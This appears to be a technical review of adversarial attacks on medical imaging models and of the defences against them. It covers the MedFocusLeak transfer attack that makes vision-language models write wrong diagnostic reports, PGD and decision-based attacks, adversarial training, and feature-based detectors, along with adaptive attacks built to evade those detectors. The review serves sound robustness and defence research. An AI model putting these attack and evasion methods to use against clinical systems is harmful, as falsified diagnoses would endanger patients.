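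Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, designed a transfer attack for vision-language models that write reports on medical images. They assume that the provider can limit and log queries, and that the attacker therefore has few queries or none. Their attack, MedFocusLeak, works in four steps:

1. A language model makes small changes to the correct report so that it gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis.
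2. The attack writes the false report on a blank white picture and optimises this picture as a target.
3. A segmentation model marks the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis, and the attack selects ten square patches outside it.
4. The attack runs 300 steps of PGD on those patches, with an epsilon of 16/255, until four substitute models represent the scan and the target picture similarly. An extra term in the loss draws the substitutes' attention away from the diagnostic region.

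The four substitutes are versions of CLIP, a public model that matches images with captions, so the attacker needs no medical classifier and no access to the target. The attack leaves the diagnostic region unchanged, which should preserve the true label in most cases.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the attack on six models. They asked a language model to rate from 0 to 1 how far each new report had shifted toward a different but plausible diagnosis. On chest X-rays, the average rating was between 0.71 and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and BioMedLlama-Vision, 0.46 for GPT-5, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.38 for MedVLM-R1. These ratings are not success rates. The judge was instructed to treat 0.7 to 0.8 as a successful attack and 0.4 to 0.6 as partial or ambiguous, so the average result on GPT-5 was partial or ambiguous, although individual reports may have been badly wrong.

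They also ran a simpler test with 100 chest X-rays, counting any wrong class as a success. The success rate on BioMedLlama-Vision was above 90%, but the paper doesn't report how many of these X-rays the model got wrong before the attack. The attack may therefore not have caused all of the errors.

Other results also need caution. The strongest rival attack's combined score on GPT-5 is 0.225 in the text but 0.330 in the table. Two columns of the ultrasound results are labeled "predicted", so it is unclear whether anyone measured those values. The paper calls the changes imperceptible, but medical interns rated the images' quality 3.5 out of 5 on average, on a scale where 3 means noticeable changes and 5 means no visible difference.

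The choice of substitutes mattered a great deal. When Ghosh and colleagues removed the largest CLIP model from the set of four, the rating on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from about 0.46 to 0.04. An attacker who could not query the target would not know that the attack had failed, but a few queries would reveal it, far fewer than HopSkipJump needs for one image.

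## Comparing strength, and what adversarial training changes

One attack can be stronger than another because it fools a classifier more often within the same limit on changes to the image, needs a smaller change, succeeds against more defended models, or works with less access. An attack can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, HopSkipJump needs thousands of queries to match what the gradient attacks do in a few dozen steps, but it works without access to the classifier's weights.

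An asterisk in the table marks a result from medical images. The other entries are based on images of digits, everyday photographs or the design of the attack.

| Attack | Within a fixed limit | Smallest change | Against adversarially trained models | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Usually weaker than PGD* | Not designed to find it | Slightly weaker than PGD* | Weights |
| PGD | Fools undefended classifiers on nearly every image* | Needs a new run for each limit | Leaves many images correctly classified* | Weights, or a similar substitute model* |
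| Carlini and Wagner | PGD hybrid about equal to PGD* | Very small L2 changes | PGD hybrid within 4 points of PGD* | Weights; L2 version transferred badly on X-rays* |
| Spatial | Shares no limit with pixel attacks; deformation alone failed on CT organ outlines* | Under one pixel of movement, but a large L2 change | Often succeeds where pixel attacks fail | Weights for flow fields, labels for rotations |
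| Decision-based | Close to gradient attacks after thousands of queries | A few grey levels per value after 20,000 queries* | Mostly fails on PGD-trained digit networks | Labels only* |

Spatial attacks have the least medical evidence. The only asterisk in that row refers to a network that outlines organs rather than making a diagnosis.

### Several attacks on the same classifiers

For their survey, Dong and colleagues ran several attacks on the same ResNet-18 networks. The table gives accuracy on their two-class tasks. "CW" here is a bounded version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, and Square Attack uses the network's scores but not its weights.

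| Attack | Retina, 1/255 | Retina, 4/255 | Skin, 1/255 | Skin, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 71.3% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| FGSM | 47.1% | 27.9% | 41.5% | 34.5% |
| PGD | 21.3% | 1.7% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| CW | 15.8% | 1.3% | 37.5% | 2.1% |
| Square Attack | 13.3% | 0.0% | 45.1% | 2.9% |
| AutoAttack | 12.8% | 0.0% | 36.9% | 1.6% |

On retinal images, Square Attack beat PGD with far less information about the model. Knowing the weights can't make an attacker weaker, so PGD must have performed below its potential. A likely reason is its step size of 1/255. At a limit of 1/255, each step was as large as the limit itself, which left no room for fine adjustment.

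A different problem seems to have weakened PGD on skin images. It left 12.5% of them correctly classified at 4/255 and 12.8% at 8/255, even though the larger limit allows every change the smaller one does. The margin loss lowered accuracy to 2.1%. On two-class tasks, the two losses should give the same steps unless the other class's probability rounds to zero, which may have happened on images where the network was very confident.

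AutoAttack was the strongest attack overall, but it took more than 30 times as long as PGD on both sets of images, which helps explain why medical papers often test nothing stronger than PGD.

Curl and colleagues argue that success rate is a poor measure of strength because it is almost unrelated to the size of the change. Across their 3,500 combinations, the correlation between success rate and L2 distance was 0.03. Raising epsilon from 2/255 to 32/255 increased the transfer success rate on convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%. But they counted every misclassified image as a success, and networks with no medical training would misclassify most of these images before any attack, so the success rate would be high and about the same whatever the attacker did.

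### Converting distances

Bounded attacks usually come with an L-infinity limit, while minimum-norm and decision-based attacks often come with an L2 distance. The two can be put on a similar scale through the root-mean-square change $r$, a kind of average change per value. If an image has $n$ values, then

$$\|\delta\|_2 = r\sqrt{n}$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. Changing every value by 1/255 therefore gives an L2 distance of 388/255, or about 1.52. The same faint change gives a different distance in an image of another size:

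| Image | Values | L2 distance if every value changes by 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.11 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.22 |
| 224 × 224, grey | 50,176 | 0.88 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1.52 |
| 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 | 2.03 |

An L2 distance of 2 is about 18 grey levels per value on a handwritten digit, which anyone would notice, but only 1.3 levels on a 224 by 224 colour image. In Li's tests on CT, HopSkipJump's mean distance of 12.16 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8/255, and GBBA's 4.56 to about 3/255. Both conversions assume that pixels run from 0 to 1. If they ran from −1 to 1, the changes would be half as large.

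The conversion allows a rough comparison of how much two attacks alter an image, even when the images differ in size. On Li's three tasks, HopSkipJump's median change after 20,000 queries was between 2.6 and 4.2 grey levels. PGD with full access fooled nearly every one of Ma and colleagues' two-class classifiers at 1/255, or one grey level. So an attacker who sees only labels seems to need a change several times larger, although the networks and images differ too much to give an exact ratio.

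Expressing an L2 distance as an average change per value does not turn it into an L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any value. If an average change of 8/255 is spread like ordinary random noise, the largest of the 150,528 changes will be around 36 grey levels, far above an L-infinity limit of 8/255. An average distance across images also can't give a success rate, because a few images that need very large changes can raise the average, as they did for HopSkipJump on CT.

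The conversion to grey levels also doesn't measure how visible a change is. A change of 3 grey levels on average could be faint noise over the whole X-ray or a bright spot over one lung. The conversion is close to useless for spatial attacks, since a movement too small to see can produce a large L2 distance.

### Sixteen papers on chest X-rays

Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers, published from 2018 to 2021, on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers. Each used a single dataset. Nine tested only two-class tasks, and nine tested only one network design. Fourteen used attacks that can be strong, such as PGD, but ran them with few steps and small perturbation limits. Only two tested a strong defence, while five others tested weak defences or ones that researchers had already broken. Five considered an attacker with less than full access to the model.

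These criticisms cover several papers discussed earlier, including those by Finlayson, Ma, Tian, Tripathi and their co-authors. The review mistakenly reports that Ma and colleagues' classifiers became less vulnerable as the number of classes grew, when Ma and colleagues concluded the opposite.

Ghamizi and colleagues then ran their own tests on three large X-ray datasets, with seven networks that each scored 18 diseases. Six of the networks were DenseNet-121s trained on different collections of X-rays, and the seventh was a ResNet. The main attack was PGD with 25 steps at 1/255. Since an X-ray can show several diseases, they measured "k-robust accuracy", the overlap between the $k$ diseases that the network ranks highest and the $k$ highest in the true labels. These are the DenseNets' results for $k = 1$:

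| Network trained on | NIH images | CheXpert images | PadChest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.78% | 34.38% | 3.31% |
| CheXpert | 1.62% | 0.88% | 1.31% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 11.78% | 12.06% |
| MIMIC | 8.16% | 5.72% | 17.47% |
| RSNA | 8.09% | 5.38% | 7.22% |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest | 4.78% | 5.56% | 8.62% |

The network trained on NIH images came first on two of the datasets and second to last on PadChest. The ranking also changed with the metric. On NIH images, the NIH network led for $k = 1$, but for $k = 3$ the PadChest network led with 34.94% to the NIH network's 21.41%. DenseNet did better than ResNet on NIH images and worse on PadChest images.

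The sharpest reversal in ranking came from a targeted attack that pushed each network towards diseases that seldom occur together with the one it had predicted. The RSNA network was the most robust by average output error but the least robust by k-robust accuracy, which was 0% for both $k = 1$ and $k = 3$.

These reversals matter when choosing a classifier, but the tests don't show how robust the networks were, because the tables give no scores for unaltered images. When Ghamizi and colleagues attacked the NIH network with images built on five other networks, its score stayed between 15.66% and 15.81%. This narrow range suggests that the transferred images had almost no effect and that the network would have scored about 15.8% without any attack. If so, much of the ranking reflects how well each network suited the dataset to begin with.

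There are also signs that PGD was not working properly. For $k = 1$, accuracy under attack rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the limit grew, which Ghamizi and colleagues suggest may mean that 25 steps were too few. The targeted attack cut the NIH network's score from 13.78% to 2.69%, even though any image that succeeds as a targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one. Their claim that a 100% success rate for PGD on X-rays is "far from true" therefore needs to be tested with a stronger attack.

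The metric also has a problem: for $k = 3$, part of the score depends on how ties are broken. The true labels are only 0 or 1, so an X-ray with one disease has 17 labels tied for second place.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. At each training step, software attacks the current network, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images:

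$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The attack solves the inner maximization, and training solves the outer minimization. Standard adversarial training keeps epsilon fixed. Xu and colleagues object that a small epsilon gives too little protection and a large one reduces accuracy too much, so their first method, MPAdvT, varies it. It attacks about half of the training batches, each with a random epsilon between 0.01 and 0.04 and between one and five steps. Their second method, MAAdvT, adds a penalty when the attack changes the network's probabilities, with a larger penalty for images the network already gets wrong.

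They tested both against PGD with four steps at 4/255:

| Training | Melanoma | Retinopathy | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | 87.5% | 89.0% | 86.5% |
| Ordinary, under attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| Standard adversarial, under attack | 80.2% | 25.0% | 81.6% |
| MPAdvT, under attack | 82.4% | 31.1% | 83.9% |
| MAAdvT, under attack | 82.8% | 34.0% | – |

A four-step attack is a weak test. Under the same attack, an undefended VGG19 still classified 52.79% of melanoma images correctly. Xu and colleagues also don't report the defended networks' accuracy on unaltered images, which makes the melanoma and X-ray results hard to interpret. If four in five lesions in the test set were benign, a network that classified every lesion as benign would score 80% with or without an attack. The near-zero flip rates they measured after training would also fit that explanation.

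Dong and colleagues tested MPAdvT too, along with other variants of adversarial training, and did report clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images. These are their two-class results, with PGD at 8/255:

| Training | Retina, clean | Retina, PGD | Skin, clean | Skin, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 0.0% | 64.9% | 12.8% |
| Standard adversarial | 58.8% | 43.3% | 61.2% | 35.1% |
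| TRADES | 62.1% | 25.8% | 62.3% | 21.5% |
| MART | 55.0% | 49.2% | 61.1% | 34.5% |
| MPAdvT | 59.5% | 44.5% | 61.2% | 38.0% |
| HAT | 62.5% | 21.3% | 68.6% | 25.7% |

On retinal images, every defence lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points. On skin images, four of them lowered it by 3 or 4 points, and HAT raised it by almost 4. MART looks the most robust on the retina task, but its clean accuracy is only 55.0%. If the two classes are about the same size, that is hardly better than guessing, and a classifier that ignores the image would lose no accuracy under attack.

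As expected, the margin loss made little difference on the defended two-class networks. With more than two classes, it made the attack somewhat stronger on retinal images, lowering MPAdvT's accuracy at 8/255 to 30.8%, compared with 34.3% under PGD with cross-entropy.

The drop in performance on clean images can be much smaller. Rao and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays with attacks limited to 4/255, and its average AUROC on clean images fell only from 0.878 to 0.876. Under ten-step PGD at the same limit, it was still 0.807. They had first trained the network on clean images alone and then gave those images 60% of the weight in the loss, which probably helped. The AUROC fell sharply under perturbations larger than the training limit.

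Researchers trained VGG16 networks to recognise malignant lesions on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI, with accuracies of 75.4%, 76.4% and 93.6%. PGD perturbations of 0.004, about one grey level, reduced these to 25.6%, 23.9% and 6.4%. In each case the accuracies before and after add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would on a two-class task if the attack reversed nearly every answer, including those that were wrong to begin with. The accuracy that remained on CT and mammograms is therefore not a sign of resistance.

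Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by up to 42.9 points on CT, 35.7 on mammograms and 73.2 on MRI, but helped less as the test perturbations grew. Training with too small an epsilon gave little protection, while too large an epsilon stopped the networks from learning, so they did badly on both clean and attacked images.

### Defended models of 2025 and 2026

Recent work gives a better picture of the cost because it tests with stronger attacks. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained defended networks on five sets of medical images, including tissue samples, retinal OCT and chest X-rays. They used TRADES, whose loss adds a penalty for any change that the attack makes to the network's probabilities:

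$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Mouton and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5 and trained against ten-step PGD with a limit of 4/255. Under AutoAttack with the same limit, the defended networks had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 57% to 74%, while ordinary networks fell to almost zero.

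Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points. On tissue images it fell from 88.55% to 76.08%, and on OCT from 82.90% to 72.60%. To explain this loss, Mouton and colleagues altered each training image so that an ordinary network gave it a random wrong label, then relabelled the image with that wrong answer. To a radiologist, the whole training set would look mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on these images reached 81.62% on ordinary pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. The faint patterns that PGD manipulates must therefore carry real information about the diagnosis, and a network that learns to ignore them loses that information.

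Adversarial training has a benefit apart from security. When the test images had noise, blur, altered contrast or compression, the defended networks did better than the undefended ones on four of the five datasets. On OCT, accuracy was 60.90% with the defence and 27.72% without it. A hospital with varied equipment might accept a lower score on clean images for this improvement. Mouton and colleagues didn't try training ordinary networks on such corruptions, which would take less computation and might provide much of the same improvement.

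Their images measured only 32 by 32 pixels. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many pixels, and small changes to each pixel can add up to a larger effect on the logits, so the same robustness at 4/255 may be harder to reach at the image sizes diagnostic software uses.

Defended models usually lose clean accuracy in other studies too. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes this loss as typical of earlier methods. For everyday photographs, *VanillaBench* (2026) compared defended models with ordinary ones of the same design, to separate the effect of the defence from that of the architecture, and still found a substantial loss.

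### Why pixel training can miss spatial attacks

Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to the kinds of changes used in training. With a limit of 8/255, those changes alter no pixel by more than 8 grey levels. A spatial attack can change the pixels along an edge by far more than that, so the resulting image lies outside the range covered in training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns more generally that training on images from one attack can overfit a network to that type of attack.

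*Joint Adversarial Training* measured the effect on small colour photographs. Its spatial attack works much like PGD, except that each step changes the displacements instead of the pixel values, and the projection shortens any displacement above the limit. The limit was 0.3 pixels, about 1% of the image's width. These are the accuracies of networks trained with multi-step attacks:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | Spatial, 0.3 pixels | Both together |
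|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Pixel attacks | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Spatial attacks | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Both | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |

Pixel training protected against spatial attacks, but much less than spatial training did, and neither protected much against the two attacks combined. Training on both helped most against the combination but lowered clean accuracy by 19 points. The amount of protection that carries over also depends on the images. On photographs of house numbers, a pixel-trained network still classified 76.7% correctly under the spatial attack, compared with 7.3% for an ordinary network.

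A faster version, which trains on one-step attacks, looked better still, with 92.1% accuracy on clean images and 64.0% under PGD with 20 steps. With 100 steps, accuracy under PGD fell to 52.7%. The 20-step test therefore overstated the network's robustness, and a longer attack might lower accuracy further.

None of the medical studies above ran a spatial attack on an adversarially trained diagnostic classifier. If 1% of the image width is also the right limit for these classifiers, an attack could move parts of a 224 by 224 image by up to 2.2 pixels. That is enough to push a borderline heart across the threshold for cardiomegaly, so a tester would have to check whether the true labels still hold, as well as checking the network's predictions.

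### When a defence only hides the gradient

To check whether a network that withstands PGD is only masking its gradients, a tester can run PGD within a set perturbation limit, then run HopSkipJump with the same distance measure on the images that the network still classifies correctly. If HopSkipJump finds a misclassification within that limit, PGD should have found it too.

Suppose a classifier still labels 90 of 100 X-rays correctly after PGD at an L2 limit of 3, and HopSkipJump then changes the label on 60 of those 90 within the same limit. Robust accuracy is at most 30%, although PGD alone gave 90%. In Chen and colleagues' tests on digit networks, HopSkipJump broke the distilled networks but mostly failed on the PGD-trained one.

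The check works in one direction only, because if HopSkipJump also fails, it may just have run out of queries. This is a concern on medical images, where Li's median L2 distances after 20,000 queries ranged from 3.89 to 6.33 on classifiers with no defence. At an L2 limit of 1.52, most of those images would have seemed safe from HopSkipJump, even though an attacker with access to the weights could probably have fooled the classifiers easily. The tester needs a larger limit or many more queries, and should first confirm that the attack succeeds on an undefended copy of the network.

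A positive result also doesn't show what went wrong. Square Attack beat PGD on Dong and colleagues' retinal images, but that network had no defence that could hide its gradient. Before blaming a defence, a tester should rerun PGD with more, smaller steps and the margin loss.

Some signs that an attack is too weak are visible without running another attack. In *Joint Adversarial Training*, one network trained with a simplified attack classified 91.8% of clean images correctly and 95.5% of images attacked with FGSM. An attack that raises accuracy is clearly not finding the network's weaknesses, and PGD cut the same network's accuracy to 32.6%. A milder sign is that images made on another network do more damage than a direct attack, which shouldn't happen. FGSM lowered the AUROC of Rao and colleagues' defended X-ray network to 0.858 using that network's own gradient, but to 0.840 using images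 made on an undefended ResNet-50.

Rao and colleagues also tested a defence called pixel deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. With this defence, the AUROC fell to 0.703 on clean images and was between 0.68 and 0.70 under attack. But they generated the attacked images using a network without the defence, so the attack did not account for deflection. They describe part of this test as white-box, but a white-box attack would have to include the deflection step. Because that step is random, the attack would need to average its gradient over many runs or use a decision-based method designed for random outputs, such as PopSkipJump.

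## Detecting attacked images by software and by eye

A detector gives every incoming image a suspicion score, so that staff can set aside the images that score too high. It doesn't change the classifier, unlike adversarial training, which usually makes the classifier somewhat less accurate on clean images. The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one.

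### What the detectors measure

Before a network computes its logits, it turns the image into several layers of intermediate numbers, called features. Most detectors tested on medical images examine these features instead of the pixels. They work only if attacked images have features that unattacked images rarely have.

Kernel density measures how many training images have similar features. Suppose the network assigns image $x$ to class $k$, and let $h(x)$ be the image's features in the second-last layer. The detector compares them with the features of the training images in that class, $X_k$:

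$$\text{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x) - h(x')\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution shrinks with distance. With $\sigma$ at 1, three training images at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 give a density of about 0.42. If the distances are 2.5, 3 and 3.5, the density is about 0.0007, so the new image lies where its supposed class has almost no examples.

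Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends on how the distances to the nearest neighbours are spread. If $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest of $n$ neighbours, then

$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{r_i}{r_n}\right)^{-1}$$

An image whose nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.7, while one with neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 has a LID of 12.5, although the farthest neighbour is at the same distance in both cases. An image whose features lie outside the main cluster tends to have a high LID because its neighbours are all at about the same distance. The detector computes LID separately in every layer.

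A deep-feature detector is an ordinary classifier that learns to tell clean images from attacked ones by training on their features, without using such summaries.

### Scores against four attacks

Ma and colleagues tested four detectors on their networks for retinal, chest X-ray and skin images. Two used kernel density and LID, with a logistic regression to turn the values into a suspicion score. The third was a random forest trained on the features of the second-last layer, and the fourth was a support vector machine (SVM), another standard classifier, trained on coarsely rounded features. All four learned from about 80% of the test images and their attacked versions, and Ma and colleagues measured the AUROC on the rest:

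| Images | Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | CW (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Kernel density | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Retina | LID | 94.20% | 99.63% | 99.52% | 99.20% |
| Retina | Deep features | 99.97% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.99% |
| Retina | Rounded features | 98.87% | 99.82% | 99.91% | 99.95% |
| Chest X-ray | Kernel density | 99.29% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
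| Chest X-ray | LID | 78.40% | 96.92% | 95.20% | 96.74% |
| Chest X-ray | Deep features | 99.97% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Chest X-ray | Rounded features | 87.63% | 96.35% | 92.07% | 99.16% |
| Skin | Kernel density | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Skin | LID | 64.83% | 95.37% | 92.72% | 95.90% |
| Skin | Deep features | 98.65% | 99.77% | 99.48% | 99.78% |
| Skin | Rounded features | 86.53% | 89.27% | 95.45% | 93.92% |

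Detectors based on kernel density and on plain deep features detected nearly all the attacked images. Ma and colleagues note that the same kinds of detector often score below 80% against some attacks on everyday photographs.

FGSM was the weakest attack but the hardest for LID to detect, probably because it takes a single step, while the other three attacks keep pushing the features further from their starting point. The Carlini and Wagner column comes from the bounded hybrid, so it doesn't show how well the detectors would catch the smallest change that fools the classifier.

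Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on one attack and tested them on the other three. Every AUROC was 100%, which they take as further proof that medical attacks are easy to detect. But they built the training and test sets from the same images, so the detectors had already seen every clean test image and could have scored 100% by memorising them. Testing on images from new patients would show how much of the result holds without this overlap.

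### Why attacked medical images stand out

Ma and colleagues compared maps of the image regions that most influenced the network's answer before and after an attack. In a photograph of a cat, the most influential region moved from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In medical images, it moved from the lesion to regions unrelated to the diagnosis. They also found that medical images activate only a small part of the network's deeper layers, and they argue that a small distortion there is easier to notice. These observations come from a handful of example images, so they are limited evidence for the explanation.

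Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, explain the outliers by the arithmetic of the last layer. In a two-class network, let $w_{it}$ be the weight that connects feature $i$ to the logit of the target class $t$, and $w_{ir}$ the weight that connects it to the other class. The gradient of the cross-entropy for the target label is then

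$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = (1 - p_t)\,(w_{ir} - w_{it})$$

The weights stay fixed during an attack, so the bracket never changes and only the factor in front shrinks. Every step therefore pushes the same features up and the same others down. After enough steps, these features reach values that real images seldom have.

This argument applies equally to photographs, so it can't explain why attacks on medical images are easier to detect. To find out, Yao and colleagues ran an attack designed only to raise a network's feature values as far as possible while changing each pixel by at most 1/256. In one late layer, the average feature value rose from 0.375 to 2.048 on retinal images but only from 0.190 to 0.264 on small everyday photographs.

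Image size could account for part of that gap. The photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, so the attack has far more pixels to change in a retinal image. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with chest X-rays and a collection of larger photographs, and the medical features still changed more. It also found that 3D brain scans were easier to attack than 2D images, and that halving the scans' resolution in each direction made them more robust, so size also matters.

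### Attacks designed to evade a detector

Ma and colleagues used only non-adaptive attacks, which target the classifier alone, so the high scores apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or ignores it.

Researchers already had reason to doubt such scores. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten published detectors, including one based on kernel density, by giving the attack a new loss function that took the detector into account. They concluded that adversarial examples need not have the properties researchers had thought typical of them.

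Yao and colleagues applied a similar idea to medical images. Their attack penalizes altered images whose features, in any layer, differ from those of normal images in the target class. The attacker needs the classifier's weights but doesn't need to know which detector is in use. They tested the attack against kernel density, LID, two detectors trained on features, Mahalanobis distance and Bayesian uncertainty. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features are from their average, allowing for how much they normally vary. Bayesian uncertainty measures how much the logits vary when the software randomly switches off features.

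The table gives each detector's AUROC without and with the penalty, at a limit of 1/256. "CW" is again the bounded hybrid.

| Detector | X-ray, PGD | X-ray, CW | Retina, CW | Brain CT, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100 → 82.3% | 99.2 → 71.5% | 99.5 → 74.7% | 100 → 60.6% |
| LID | 100 → 49.1% | 99.2 → 64.5% | 98.8 → 73.4% | 100 → 58.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100 → 0.0% | 100 → 22.4% | 99.8 → 33.0% | 100 → 0.0% |
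| SVM on features | 100 → 5.8% | 100 → 21.2% | 99.8 → 27.0% | 100 → 77.9% |
| Neural network on features | 100 → 33.7% | 100 → 61.6% | 100 → 62.6% | – |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 49.2 → 26.2% | 98.3 → 26.2% | 93.0 → 32.8% | 100 → 38.5% |

The disguised attacks still fooled the classifier on at least 90.9% of the images in each column. When the detectors were set to reject 10% of clean images, already a lot for a hospital, kernel density caught 98.4% of the ordinary CW X-rays but only 15.7% of the disguised ones. LID's detection rate fell from 98.4% to 14.4%. Rejecting 10% of images at random would catch 10% of the disguised ones.

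An AUROC far below 50% means that attacked scans usually scored as more typical than clean ones, and at 0.0% they always did. Yao and colleagues explain that their penalty pulls the features of attacked images closer to the average than those of real images. Software that also rejected scans too close to the average would catch these, at least until the attacker weakened the penalty. Yao and colleagues trained the detectors on ordinary attacks and didn't retrain them on disguised ones, so their results show that a fixed detector can fail badly, but not how well a retrained one would do.

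Yao and colleagues also tried Carlini and Wagner's method of evading kernel density. It fooled the classifier every time and evaded kernel density better than their own attack did, reducing that detector's AUROC to 51.6% on retinal images and 58.2% on X-rays. But on the retinal images, LID still had an AUROC of 90.9%, and the neural network on features had 95.0%. A hospital that ran several detectors would have caught many of these images, whereas Yao and colleagues' attack weakened all the detectors at once.

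Two other attacks in the comparison imitate the features of another real image. One attack's five retinal scores are identical to the other's five X-ray scores, which looks like a copying error. It affects the ranking of the rival attacks but not the scores quoted here.

Hiding an attack from detectors is harder without the classifier's weights. Yao and colleagues trained substitute networks of the same design on the same data, and used those to make the altered images. With a limit of 4/256 and a ResNet-50, adding the penalty lowered LID's AUROC on retinal images from 99.5% to 68.0%. On X-rays, LID's AUROC fell only from 79.5% to 71.5%, and kernel density's from 92.6% to 89.4%. The penalty also lowered the attack's success rate on X-rays from 85.8% to 76.4%. An attacker would seldom have the hospital's own training data, so a real attacker's substitutes would probably be worse than these.

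Feature detectors may also raise false alarms about unusual patients. Yao and colleagues turned their penalty into a detector and tested it on clean images with artificial lesions pasted in. On X-rays, it separated those images from normal ones with an AUROC of at least 94.4%. They present this as a possible use of the method, but it also suggests that such a detector could flag a rare disease as readily as an attack, so somebody would still have to look at every image it rejected.

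### Detection and the size of the change

Ma and colleagues did not test how their detection scores depend on epsilon, but Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) varied epsilon in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*. They attacked VGG16 networks that recognised cancer on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI. Two of their five detectors, a ResNet and a DenseNet, classified the image directly. The other three classified features extracted by a separate DenseNet.

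All five detectors were trained on images attacked with BIM. The table gives the share of images that each detector correctly labelled as clean or attacked, first at an epsilon of 0.004 (about one grey level) and then at 0.008 (about two). Half the test images were clean, so guessing would give 50%.

| Detector, tested on BIM | Lung CT | Mammogram | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 99.2% / 99.3% | 100% / 100% | 85.8% / 88.4% |
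| DenseNet | 98.4% / 99.1% | 98.7% / 100% | 75.8% / 91.7% |
| Logistic regression | 87.6% / 92.3% | 69.8% / 83.0% | 87.0% / 95.3% |
| Random forest | 81.2% / 89.1% | 61.7% / 75.9% | 70.9% / 97.9% |
| SVM | 86.9% / 91.4% | 68.7% / 80.6% | 81.3% / 84.1% |

Larger changes were easier to detect in nearly every case. The random forest did little better than guessing on the fainter mammogram attacks, while the ResNet made no mistakes. Training a detector on very faint attacks helped it find other faint ones, but when the changes in the training images became too small, the detector could no longer learn to tell attacked images from clean ones.

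Joel and colleagues find this pattern fairly reassuring because the attacks that escape detection also do less damage to the classifier. That is true when the attacker applies the same epsilon to every image. But someone who wants to alter one scan can use a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier on that scan. If the image is already close to the decision boundary, that change may be too faint for these detectors.

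They also compared detection with adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The accuracy for detection covers only the images the detector let through and the clean images it wrongly rejected, which count as errors.

| Defence | Lung CT | Mammogram | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.58% | 50.18% | 50.00% |
| Detection | 75.63% | 76.43% | 74.07% |
| Adversarial training | 75.76% | 66.61% | 87.88% |
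| Both | 77.59% | 70.36% | 79.99% |

Combining the two defences gave the best result only on CT, by two points. On mammograms the combination did worse than detection alone, and on MRI it did worse than training alone. The paper's conclusion that the combination may be more secure is therefore stronger than its accuracy figures support. All the attacks were white-box and none was adaptive, so the table doesn't show how the defences perform against an attacker who tries to evade the detector.

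### Adding noise and watching the answer

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) uses a much simpler test. The software adds faint random noise to an image eight times and records the median change in the classifier's output. The noise should barely change the output for a clean image, but it should move the output for an attacked image back towards the original diagnosis, because it disrupts the attacker's carefully chosen pattern. The software flags an image when the change is more than twice the standard deviation of the changes measured on clean images.

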